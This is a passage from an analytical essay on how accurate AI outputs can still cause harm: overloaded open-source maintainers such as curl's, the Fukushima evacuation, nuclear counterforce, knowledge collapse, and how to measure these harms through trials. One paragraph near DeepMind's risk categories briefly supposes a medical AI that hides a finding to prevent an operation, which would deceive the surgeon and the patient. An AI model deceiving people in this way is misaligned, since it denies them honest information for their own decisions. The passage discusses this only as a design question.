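Mozilla fared much better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Mozilla employs engineers who know the browser's code and could fix a flaw without first persuading an outside volunteer to look at it. Most copies of Firefox also update themselves, so users get a patch soon after its release. Companies that used another of Anthropic's tools patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic similarly says they were fast because they were mostly repairing their own code.

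This comparison gives limited support to the view that the response matters more than the number of findings. The Firefox figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or what other work Mozilla's engineers put off. Firefox is also one product, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, some of which may have had nobody available to fix the flaws.

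### Seven reports a week and five repairs

Suppose a project receives seven valid reports a week and its maintainers can handle five. The queue grows by two a week, so 52 reports are waiting after 26 weeks. If the maintainers take them in order, a report that arrives then will wait more than ten weeks. Seven is a realistic number of reports for curl, which received that many in one week in April, although Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, says the team confirmed only one.

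After about 32 weeks, 64 reports are waiting, and a new one will take 90 days to reach the front of the queue. From then on, a finder who strictly followed the 90-day convention would publish flaws before anyone had fixed them.

A better detector would not help this project. If it raised the number of valid reports from seven to ten a week, the maintainers would still handle 130 in 26 weeks, but the backlog would be 130 instead of 52. At seven reports a week, two more repairs a week would stop the backlog from growing. Similarly, in the German study, screening more jobseekers was often worth more than improving the predictions.

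All 52 flaws were in the program before anyone reported them, so the queue does not in itself put users in new danger. The findings make users worse off only if the reports leak, someone publishes a flaw too early, or the extra reports delay a repair that the maintainers would otherwise have made sooner. Delay is the most likely of these in an overloaded project, and it depends on the order in which the maintainers handle the reports.

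### Repairing the serious flaws first

Suppose one of the seven weekly reports describes a serious flaw and the other six describe minor ones. The table compares two ways of working through the same reports. A "flaw-week" is one flaw left unfixed for one week.

| After 26 weeks | In order of arrival | Serious flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Reports handled | 130 | 130 |
| Reports waiting | 52 | 52 |
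| Serious flaws waiting | About 7 | 0 |
| Flaw-weeks, serious | About 97 | 0 |
| Flaw-weeks, minor | About 579 | 676 |

If leaving a serious flaw open for a week does 50 times as much harm as leaving a minor one open, the total harm from waiting is about 5,400 units when flaws are fixed in order of arrival and 676 when serious flaws are fixed first. Sorting removes seven-eighths of the harm without any extra repairs. An outsider who counted only the waiting reports would see no difference between the two projects.

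In September, curl's overloaded team received a report of a flaw found by Anthropic's AI scanner and rated it high, the second most serious of its four levels. Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE*, says the team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to release the patch sooner. The new version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

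Sorting reports has drawbacks for users too. Since 26 October, the curl team has told finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Outsiders can then help assess and patch the minor flaws, but attackers can also read about them before a fixed version is available. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and says the team saw no way to avoid it. He attributes the change entirely to the number of reports, so the volume of findings has left users slightly less safe than they would have been under the old process with a manageable number of reports.

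### How accurate the reports were

Sorting works only if somebody can tell which flaws are serious, and AI reports have been unreliable about this. In May, a scan of curl with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour explained in curl's documentation, and Stenberg called the remaining one "just a bug".

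A larger test came in November, when OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict on the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the recommendation in the one completely wrong report would have created the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem in the code, close to the 94% of checked findings that Anthropic counts as true across all projects. Only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities, although the email had described the findings that way.

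By that stricter standard, much of the work came from AI errors, so curl is not a pure case of harm from accurate findings. A model that could tell an ordinary bug from a vulnerability would have saved the maintainers a lot of trouble. However, the maintainers have also become stricter about what they count as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. Even a true report of an ordinary bug takes time to handle, and the team had yet to deal with 11 of the bugs when Stenberg wrote about the results.

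Many of the findings resemble the harmless cancers that pathologists find at autopsy. Stenberg says AI systems report problems that no user has run into, often in combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. Such combinations are almost unlimited, so a more persistent search will nearly always find more problems.

Models have also overrated the severity of real flaws. Outside experts checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% of them belonged in that range. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know more about how people use it.

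Such a difference could determine whether sorting works. In the example with seven reports a week, Claude's ratings would put about 6.4 in the urgent group. The maintainers can handle only five, so even the urgent queue would keep growing. The maintainers' own ratings would put about 3.6 there, which they could handle.

Somebody else could sort the reports before they reach the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team could work through in a few weeks. But the people checking the findings may discard an important flaw, and the maintainers would never hear of it.

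TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patches. Credits can buy AI-written patches, but someone who understands the program still has to review them. Stenberg found that a few of the patches OSS Scanner suggested were almost exactly right, but most of the repairs needed human work.

### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

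The main argument against slowing down is that attackers can use AI too. Unlike a harmless tumour, which stays harmless if no doctor looks for it, a flaw that maintainers don't know about may still be dangerous if someone else finds it. Stenberg makes this argument despite the strain on his team. He writes that other people would probably have found the same problems if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan.

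There is good evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates, though some may repeat Anthropic's own findings. These examples all involve people who reported what they found, but attackers with similar tools could presumably find many of the same flaws.

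If one company reported fewer flaws, that would also do little to reduce the total. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVE entries published by 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the 2026 entries, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Anthropic has reported many more flaws than that, but even if it stopped, most maintainers would keep receiving reports from other people.

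The case for looking for serious flaws is strong, because maintainers can move them to the front of the queue and repair them before an attacker finds them. It is weaker for minor flaws, because if a team is already repairing as many flaws as it can, reporting another one protects nobody until the queue gets shorter. The finder could hold the report for a few months with little loss, as long as someone has checked that the flaw is minor.

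### Delays, but no proven attacks

The delays and extra work are well documented. Thousands of reports have no known patch, and curl's maintainers stopped taking reports for a month to recover and now discuss minor flaws in public because they cannot keep up. But nobody has shown that an attacker has harmed anyone because the fix for a correctly reported flaw was delayed.

The best data on attacks come from VulnCheck, which compared the 442 CVE entries it attributes to Anthropic with its own list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By November, only two were on the list. It is unclear whether the attacks on those two came before or after the patches. If they came after, the problem was that users had not installed the patches, rather than that maintainers were slow to write them.

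Two in 442 is a low rate, which is evidence against the fear that every flaw AI finds will lead to disaster. But it is very weak evidence about the backlog. A flaw usually gets a public CVE entry only when a patch is ready, so the 442 exclude most of the flaws still waiting for repair. If an attacker used one of those, the victim might not know which flaw was responsible, and an outside researcher could not tell that Anthropic had reported it months earlier.

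Anthropic's ledger could eventually reveal such a case. For each finding, the company publishes a code calculated from the flaw's details. The code doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. If attackers use a flaw on the list, researchers could then work out whether Anthropic already knew about it and when the maintainers received the report. They would have to rely on Anthropic's records for some dates, and so far the company has updated the ledger only occasionally and in large batches.

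## Whether the same pattern could cause a catastrophe

The harms described so far mostly fell on one patient, suspect or team of programmers at a time. A catastrophe would require a response that harmed many thousands of people at once. Nobody has documented a catastrophe that began with an accurate AI output. The closest evidence comes from a mass evacuation in response to a real hazard, and there are only arguments about anything larger.

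### The Fukushima evacuation

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and the plant released radioactive material over the surrounding area. The government told everyone within 20 km to leave. In April it extended the order to places where people would receive at least 20 millisieverts (mSv) of extra radiation in a year, about nine times the natural dose in Japan. About 154,000 people left their homes, according to *Measurement of Individual Doses of Radiation by Personal Dosimeter Is Important*. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that more than 22,600 were still living elsewhere in May 2026.

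The evacuation itself killed people. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after leaving and 17 more died within three months. The total is harder to establish. By 2015 Fukushima Prefecture had counted more than 1,700 deaths as indirect results of the disaster, but "disaster-related death" is a legal category rather than a medical one. Local committees decide which deaths qualify for condolence money, without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation, and they consider only cases in which the family applies.

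*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) gives the most careful comparison of the risk of evacuating with the radiation risk. It compares 191 residents of three nursing homes that evacuated with residents of two homes in a neighbouring city that did not. In the first 90 days, the death rate rose about eightfold in the homes that evacuated and about two and a half times in the homes that stayed. The researchers estimated that the evacuated residents lost 11,000 days of life in total, including about 880 that they would have lost anyway from the shock of the disaster. By leaving in March instead of June, the residents and 184 staff avoided enough radiation to save about 27 days of life in total.

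The balance depends heavily on age, as the study's estimates for individual women show.

| | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Resident in her 80s with low or moderate care needs, in a home that evacuated | 53 |
| Similar resident, in a home that stayed | 3.9 |
| Woman aged 80 who receives 100 mSv | 1.4 |
| Woman aged 20 who receives 100 mSv | 49 |

Even at a dose of 100 mSv, far more than people near these homes received, the older woman would have been safer staying if she could still get care, though a healthy 20-year-old might well have been right to leave.

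But good care was not guaranteed for those who stayed. The three homes were 20 to 30 km from the plant, where the government had told people to stay indoors, and staff chose to leave partly because medicine was running short. Nobody knew whether the reactors would get worse. Murakami and colleagues did not measure the risks of waiting until June, and explicitly declined to blame the homes for leaving.

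People closer to the plant also avoided more radiation. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates that evacuation spared adults up to about 40 millisieverts and infants up to about 500 milligrays to the thyroid. The evacuated infants received an average of 2 to 30 milligrays, so for some of them evacuation prevented nearly all the dose.

Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths differ widely. According to *Global health impacts of the Fukushima nuclear disaster calculated* (2012), Ten Hoeve and Jacobson calculated 15 to 1,300, compared with roughly 600 deaths from the evacuation. In *Accounting for long-term doses*, Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel think their middle estimate of 125 should be closer to 1,000. UNSCEAR warns against calculating deaths by adding up very small doses across a large population, and it expects no discernible rise in cancer. In *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual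 Report*, an article for a Japanese campaign group, Kataoka calls UNSCEAR's assessment "unilateral".

These totals reflect the radiation that people received despite the evacuation, so comparing them with the 600 evacuation deaths is misleading. A fair comparison would use the number of deaths that radiation would have caused if everyone had stayed. Callen and McKenna argue that there would have been none, because doses were too low to kill anybody even without protective measures. According to PolicyBristol, researchers calculated that evacuation added less than three months to average life expectancy and concluded that moving so many people was unnecessary.

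There is strong evidence that, at least for frail patients, a hurried evacuation did more harm than the radiation. There were also options besides leaving at once or doing nothing. In simulations that Matsumoto and colleagues describe, staying indoors for two days cut the radiation dose over a week by about 60% in a release like one at Fukushima. But hospitals can only keep patients indoors if somebody keeps the hospitals supplied.

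### Finding the weapons a country relies on hiding

The best-known argument that accurate AI could lead to a catastrophe concerns nuclear weapons. Countries deter a nuclear attack by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive it to hit back. They bury missiles in hardened silos, move them around on trucks or hide them in submarines. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that more accurate missiles have made silos less protective, and that better sensors are making trucks and submarines easier to find. AI could help with the search by analyzing more satellite images, radar data and underwater recordings than human analysts could.

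The argument that this would be dangerous has five steps:

1. An AI system reliably finds a country's mobile missiles or submarines, fast enough for an enemy to hit them before they move.
2. The country learns or suspects that its weapons are no longer safe.
3. In a crisis, it has a reason to fire them before it loses them, or at least to scatter them and let more junior officers launch them.
4. The enemy sees these preparations and takes them for the start of an attack.
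5. The enemy now has a reason to strike first too.

A war could start even if every output of the AI system is correct and neither side wants one. As in the Hirshleifer effect, accurate information destroys an arrangement that had protected both sides.

The first step requires very high reliability. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attack has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

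| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Against fifty launchers, a system that works nine times out of ten would leave five on average, and a few nuclear weapons are enough to destroy several cities. The launchers are also unlikely to survive independently of one another. If the attacker misunderstands how the crews move, many launchers could escape at once.

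The owner can also make the search harder by adding decoys. If it adds 150 convincing ones and the attacker has only 100 warheads, the attacker can hit at most half of the 200 apparent launchers, and about 25 real ones survive on average. Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will help with deception as well as searching, for instance by generating false signals, so hiding may keep pace. A leader who attacked because decoys had fooled the system would be acting on an AI error, which is a different danger from acting on accurate output.

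The third step is doubtful too, because firing first turns a possible war into a certain one. Suppose a country would suffer 80 units of harm if it fired first and 100 if the enemy disarmed it in a surprise attack. Firing first is better only if the country thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. A leader who put the chance at 20% would do much better to wait. The danger is greatest late in a crisis, when each side's preparations have made the other think an attack is more likely.

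Little historical evidence supports this step. For long periods of the Cold War, the US Navy could follow many Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union responded with quieter submarines and patrols closer to home, and did not fire first. But it also had many missiles on land, and a country with a smaller arsenal might feel more pressure to do so.

Geist and Lohn (2018) consulted experts who disagreed about whether AI could ever find weapons this well. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, points out that a rival's belief in such a system could be destabilising even if the system didn't work. It also describes how AI could make war less likely. For example, accurate information that the enemy is not preparing an attack would give a frightened government a reason to wait.

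### True reports that an AI model is dangerous

Companies also look for dangerous abilities in AI models themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, then adds safeguards if it could. An accurate report of such an ability can help others prepare, but competitors also learn from it what is possible.

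Suppose a company is considering a project to give its model a new ability. The project would cost 20 million dollars and earn 100 million if it worked. The company thinks it has a 10% chance of working, so the expected return is 10 million, less than the cost, and it stays out. Then a rival truthfully reports that its own model has the ability. If that report, even without instructions, leads the company to raise its estimate to 60%, the expected return becomes 60 million and the company goes ahead.

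Something similar happened with nuclear fission. After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence of it in January 1939, physicists in several countries realised that a bomb might be possible. The American programme began partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. Secrecy did not stop other countries from reaching the same conclusion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a programme.

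For AI, it is hard to show that any one safety report sped up a competitor. Rivals already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, and they learn a lot from using each other's products. The effect is likely to be largest when a report reveals an ability that nobody expected.

A government could also respond badly to a true report. Suppose tests correctly show that a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and the government orders the model withdrawn. The order protects hospitals if attackers have no other model as good, but otherwise it mainly hinders the people repairing the software. With the model, they might fix 40 of 100 serious flaws before attackers find them, but only 10 without it, so the order leaves another 30 open to attack.

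The test result is the same in both cases. To choose well, officials need to know which other models attackers can use and how much defenders rely on this one. Shah and colleagues list using AI to patch critical systems quickly as a defence against misuse. Officials who are short of time may act on the test result alone, because it is the evidence they have and people would blame them if they ignored it and an attack followed.

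### How accurate advice could make people stop learning

The nuclear argument depends on a crisis, but accurate AI could also do harm slowly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which better AI advice eventually leaves everyone worse off. In the model, the advice equals the truth plus unbiased random noise, and a more accurate system has less noise.

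The model rests on these assumptions:

- A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge.
- When people study their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work.
- AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
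- General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it.

Better advice therefore helps each person at first. People then reasonably put less effort into learning, because the advice covers most of what they need to know about their own case. General knowledge declines, which makes everyone's decisions worse, even those based on excellent advice. This is consistent with the free-information theorem, which concerns a single decision maker. Here, each person gains from the advice at the time but is later harmed because other people have learned less.

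The model's equations can be worked through with invented numbers. Let *e* be a person's effort and *τ* the accuracy of the AI. *X* measures general knowledge and *Y* measures knowledge of the particular case. *G*(*x*) is the chance that a guess is close enough to the truth, which here means that a bell-curve error with variance 1/*x* is smaller than 1. Each person chooses the effort that maximises

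*G*(*X*) · *G*(*Y*) − *e*²/2, with *Y* = 0.5 + *e* + *τ*

The first part is the chance of getting both the general facts and the case right, and the second is the cost of effort. General knowledge in the next period, *X*′, then follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + 20*e*) + 0.25

where 20*e* is what everyone's learning adds and 0.25 is how fast knowledge goes out of date. The table shows where this economy settles in the long run.

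| AI accuracy (*τ*) | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about general facts | Right about the case | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 90% | 62% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 43% | 85% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 89% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10% | 73% | 94% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 0.57 |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 27% | 99.9% | 0.27 |

Of the accuracies shown, 2 leaves people best off. At 10, the advice about each case is almost perfect, but people are about half as well off as they were without AI.

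Knowledge can collapse suddenly if the effort people put into learning responds strongly enough to its rewards. In the table, a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by 1%, and knowledge declines gradually as AI accuracy rises. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the same 1% fall reduces effort by more than 4%, a society that starts with too little general knowledge will see it decline towards zero. Above a certain AI accuracy, this happens however much knowledge the society starts with.

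One proposal is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate. The MIT Stone Center describes a policy that would temporarily ban AI agents so that general knowledge can recover, then permanently cap their accuracy. In the model, helping people share what they learn always raises welfare, so it is a much less risky first step.

Some evidence suggests that people have begun to share less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats, and fewer questions do not prove that programmers know less.

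The most alarming result depends on how strongly learning effort responds to AI accuracy, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may use the time they save to learn about harder problems. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people cannot pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's results about collapse.

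AI has helped scientists design new proteins, so the assumption that it adds nothing to general knowledge is already too strong in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI produces some general knowledge. Even the worst outcome then leaves people with some knowledge, but too much accuracy can still do harm if AI cannot fully replace human learning. The model is good evidence that accurate advice could be harmful in principle, but it cannot show how close any real profession is to that point.

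### How Google DeepMind's categories apply

Shah and colleagues divide the risks from AI into four areas, according to what causes the harm and how developers could prevent it. In *misuse*, a user deliberately tells the system to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system directly causes harm without realising it. *Structural risks* arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system.

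The nuclear argument and the learning model both describe structural risks, where one actor can do little to prevent the harm by changing its own behavior. One programmer who kept posting answers on Stack Overflow would make almost no difference to general knowledge, and one government that stopped searching for submarines could not stop its rivals from searching.

A hospital that removes every harmless growth is harder to classify. Nobody intends harm, so it is not misuse. It isn't clearly structural either, because the hospital alone could prevent the harm by changing its rule. The closest category is mistakes, but the detector was right and the surgeons' operations caused the harm. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything, so a case that fits none of them well is consistent with their scheme.

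The category matters because it suggests a remedy. The first remedy Shah and colleagues list for mistakes is to make AI more capable. A detector that found even more harmless growths would make this hospital more dangerous, though one that could tell which growths were harmless would help. The other remedies they list fit this case better, especially staged deployment, which would let a developer see how a few hospitals respond before selling the detector to the rest.

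Some of these cases could become misalignment as AI systems improve. Shah and colleagues use a very broad idea of what a system knows, so a medical system that could predict that a surgeon would operate needlessly on a growth, and reported the growth anyway, might count as knowingly causing harm. But if it hid the growth to prevent the operation, it would be deceiving the surgeon and the patient. Developers would have to choose between these behaviors, or train the system to report the growth along with the reasons to leave it alone.

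Shah and colleagues' strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They also leave out structural risks because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

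## How to measure these harms in systems already in use

Ordinary safety engineering works only on harms that somebody has noticed, and most evaluations of AI systems stop before anyone acts on an output. Medical researchers had recognised this gap by 1991, when *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury) set out six levels for judging a diagnostic test, from image quality to the benefit for society.

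### Six levels of evidence

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six levels to AI products. The table follows that version but adds calibration at level 2.

| Level | What researchers ask | Typical measures for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Does the system work reliably? | Error rate, agreement between repeated runs |
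| 2. Accuracy | Is the output correct? | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC, calibration |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change what the doctor believes? | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
| 4. Treatment decisions | Does it change what the doctor does? | Numbers of operations and follow-up tests |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Do patients do better? | Illness, survival, quality of life |
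| 6. Society | Is it worth the cost? | Cost of each additional year of healthy life |

Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. A detector that finds every growth and raises no false alarms is perfect at level 2, but it still fails at level 5 if patients die from surgery to remove harmless growths. The MASAI trial has so far produced evidence mainly at level 3, while the colonoscopy microsimulation estimated outcomes at levels 5 and 6 without observing them.

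Most of the harm from accurate findings begins at level 4, when treatment changes. If an AI system leaves everybody's treatment unchanged, it cannot have caused an unnecessary operation, though a patient who hears about a growth may still worry. A hospital can therefore find out fairly easily whether there is any physical harm to look for, by checking whether treatment changed. But a change in treatment may be good or bad. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) explains that researchers often measure changes in treatment because trials of health outcomes are rarely feasible, and that this works only if the new treatment benefits patients. A study that stopped at level 4 could count the removal of a harmless growth as a success.

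Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products sold in Europe and found none for about a third of them. Of the 421 papers in their latest search, 57% measured accuracy and about 24% reached level 3 or higher. That 24% includes level 3 studies, which can show that radiologists read scans better without showing that any patient's treatment changed. The search ended in March 2023, so it does not include MASAI.

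*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because a result from one hospital may not hold at another, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with the same detector.

### Trials that include the response

To reach level 5, researchers can randomly assign patients to a new test or an old one, let doctors treat them according to the results, and compare their health afterwards. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* points out that such a trial compares whole strategies of testing and treatment, not single tests. Any harm from how doctors respond to a result therefore counts against the test.

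Researchers running these trials have to choose how much to control doctors' responses to test results. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes trials in which each test result leads to a predetermined decision by the doctor. Such a trial can show what a test achieves when doctors follow a good rule. A trial in which doctors respond as they like shows what happens in practice, which may be much worse.

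A trial of hospital alerts shows how useful this kind of evidence can be. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common in hospital patients. A computer can detect it by applying a fixed rule to blood tests, so the alert is accurate in the sense that the patient's results have crossed the limit. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) studied about 6,000 patients with it at six American hospitals. Doctors saw the alert for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

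The alerts made no clear difference overall. According to the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, a summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. But Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

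If the alerts caused that difference, they led to seven extra deaths per 100 flagged patients at those two hospitals. The difference could also be due to chance, since a trial divided into enough subgroups will usually show a striking result in one of them. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson, who wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or been distracted, but did not identify "one clear culprit". A trial can reveal a possible harm without showing which part of the doctors' response to the alerts caused it.

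*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients in total. Six of the studies were randomised.

| Per 1,000 patients with acute kidney injury | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 167 | 161 |
| Kidney injury got worse | 190 | 173 |
| Had dialysis | 59 | 68 |
| Saw a kidney specialist | 135 | 196 |
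| Took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | 71 | 53 |

The difference in deaths could easily be chance. Doctors clearly changed what they did, but the rise in dialysis is hard to interpret because the additional patients may have needed it, or may have received it only because an alert made their doctors nervous. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse when the alert came with advice on care, which supports the view that institutions should fix the response to alerts. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the randomised and non-randomised studies had conflicting results on whether alerts prevent worsening.

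The kidney trial had an advantage over many trials of tests because every patient in it had the condition. Suppose a test changes the treatment of one patient in 20 and cuts those patients' risk of death from 20% to 10%. If researchers could randomise only those patients, they would need about 200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If they randomised everyone who might take the test, and everyone had the same 20% risk, the difference in death rates between the groups would shrink to half a percentage point. They would then need about 100,000 patients in each group for the same chance of detecting the benefit, or a harm of the same size.

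| What researchers randomise | Example | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the AI reading | MASAI | The effect of detection and response together |
| Whether doctors see the finding | Kidney alerts | The effect of telling doctors about flagged patients |
| What doctors do about the finding | ProtecT | Which response is better once doctors have the finding |

Hiding a true finding from doctors is ethical only while nobody knows whether seeing it would help. It was reasonable to be unsure whether kidney alerts would help, since doctors could order and read the same blood tests anyway. Hiding a possible cancer that nobody else would notice would be much harder to justify.

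### Counting excess cases

A trial that lasts 14 days, or even two years, is too short to measure overdiagnosis. Researchers have to keep counting cases until long after screening ends, as in the Mayo Clinic's lung trial, to see how far the unscreened group catches up. Any excess that remains in the screened group is their estimate of overdiagnosis.

Ending follow-up too soon makes overdiagnosis look more common than it is. Brodersen cites a large European trial of PSA screening with 47 overdiagnosed men for each prostate cancer death prevented after nine years, 37 after 11 years and 27 after 13. Longer follow-up gives screening more time to prevent deaths, which also lowers the ratio.

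A trial can underestimate overdiagnosis if people in the comparison group get tested too. In an American trial of PSA screening, more than 80% of the men who were not supposed to be screened reported having at least one PSA test. The estimate of overdiagnosis from that trial was 21%, compared with 50% to 63% from trials with less testing in the comparison group.

Without a comparison group, researchers can track how many cancers are diagnosed after people leave a screening programme. Falk, Hofvind and colleagues (2013), in *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program*, did this in Norway, where the programme had invited 702,131 women. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, women who have left should have fewer cancers than usual, and the shortfall should match the earlier excess. If there were, for example, 1,000 extra cases during screening and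 700 fewer afterwards, about 300 would be overdiagnosed. A shortfall larger than the excess means that the programme has prevented cancers, which can happen when doctors remove growths before they become cancerous.

Estimates of overdiagnosis can also depend on how researchers adjust for differences between people who attend screening and people who don't. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared 57,493 women in England who had breast cancer with 105,653 other women. *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* (Allegretto) reports that this adjustment lowered the estimated share of screen-detected cancers that were overdiagnosed from 9.5% to 3.7%.

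The size of the estimate also depends on the denominator. The adjusted estimate equals about 261 overdiagnosed women in every 100,000 who attend all their screens, or roughly 0.3%. A woman deciding whether to attend needs that figure, while one who has just had a cancer found by screening needs the 3.7%. Estimates for two programmes, or two AI systems, are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

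The number of advanced cancers gives an earlier clue. Suppose 40 people a year are diagnosed with an early cancer and 60 with an advanced one. If screening finds another 100 early cancers that are harmless, the advanced share falls from 60% to 30%, although 60 people still get an advanced cancer. Only a fall in the number of advanced cancers suggests a benefit. According to Brodersen, a Danish trial of lung screening found a smaller share of advanced cancers but no fall in their number.

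An excess of cases does not measure how much harm the findings did, because it would be the same however doctors responded to them. Researchers also have to follow what happened to patients, and Brodersen lists eight kinds of consequence to look for, including physical harm, psychological harm, cost and effects on work. Interviews can help with some of these. Researchers spoke to 15 men whose screening had found a slightly widened main artery, most of whom had probably been overdiagnosed. The men said they appreciated knowing, but the knowledge had brought anxiety and thoughts of death.

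### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Many institutions act on a score only when it crosses a cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same except in how the institution treats them, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It costs little because it uses existing records.

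*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that warned schools which pupils might drop out. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. The study covered about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The system's AUC was 0.80.

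Each score came with a margin of about three percentage points either way. Pupils got a high-risk label if the whole range lay below 78.5%, a low-risk label if it all lay above, and a moderate-risk label otherwise. A pupil scoring 75.4% was therefore labelled high risk, and one scoring 75.6% moderate risk.

The researchers took pupils within one percentage point of a cut-off and fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side. The method amounts to estimating this equation:

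*Y* = *α* + *τD* + *βx* + *γxD*

Here *Y* is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 if not, *x* is the distance from the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for pupils with the higher-risk label. The number of interest is *τ*, the jump between the two lines at the cut-off.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
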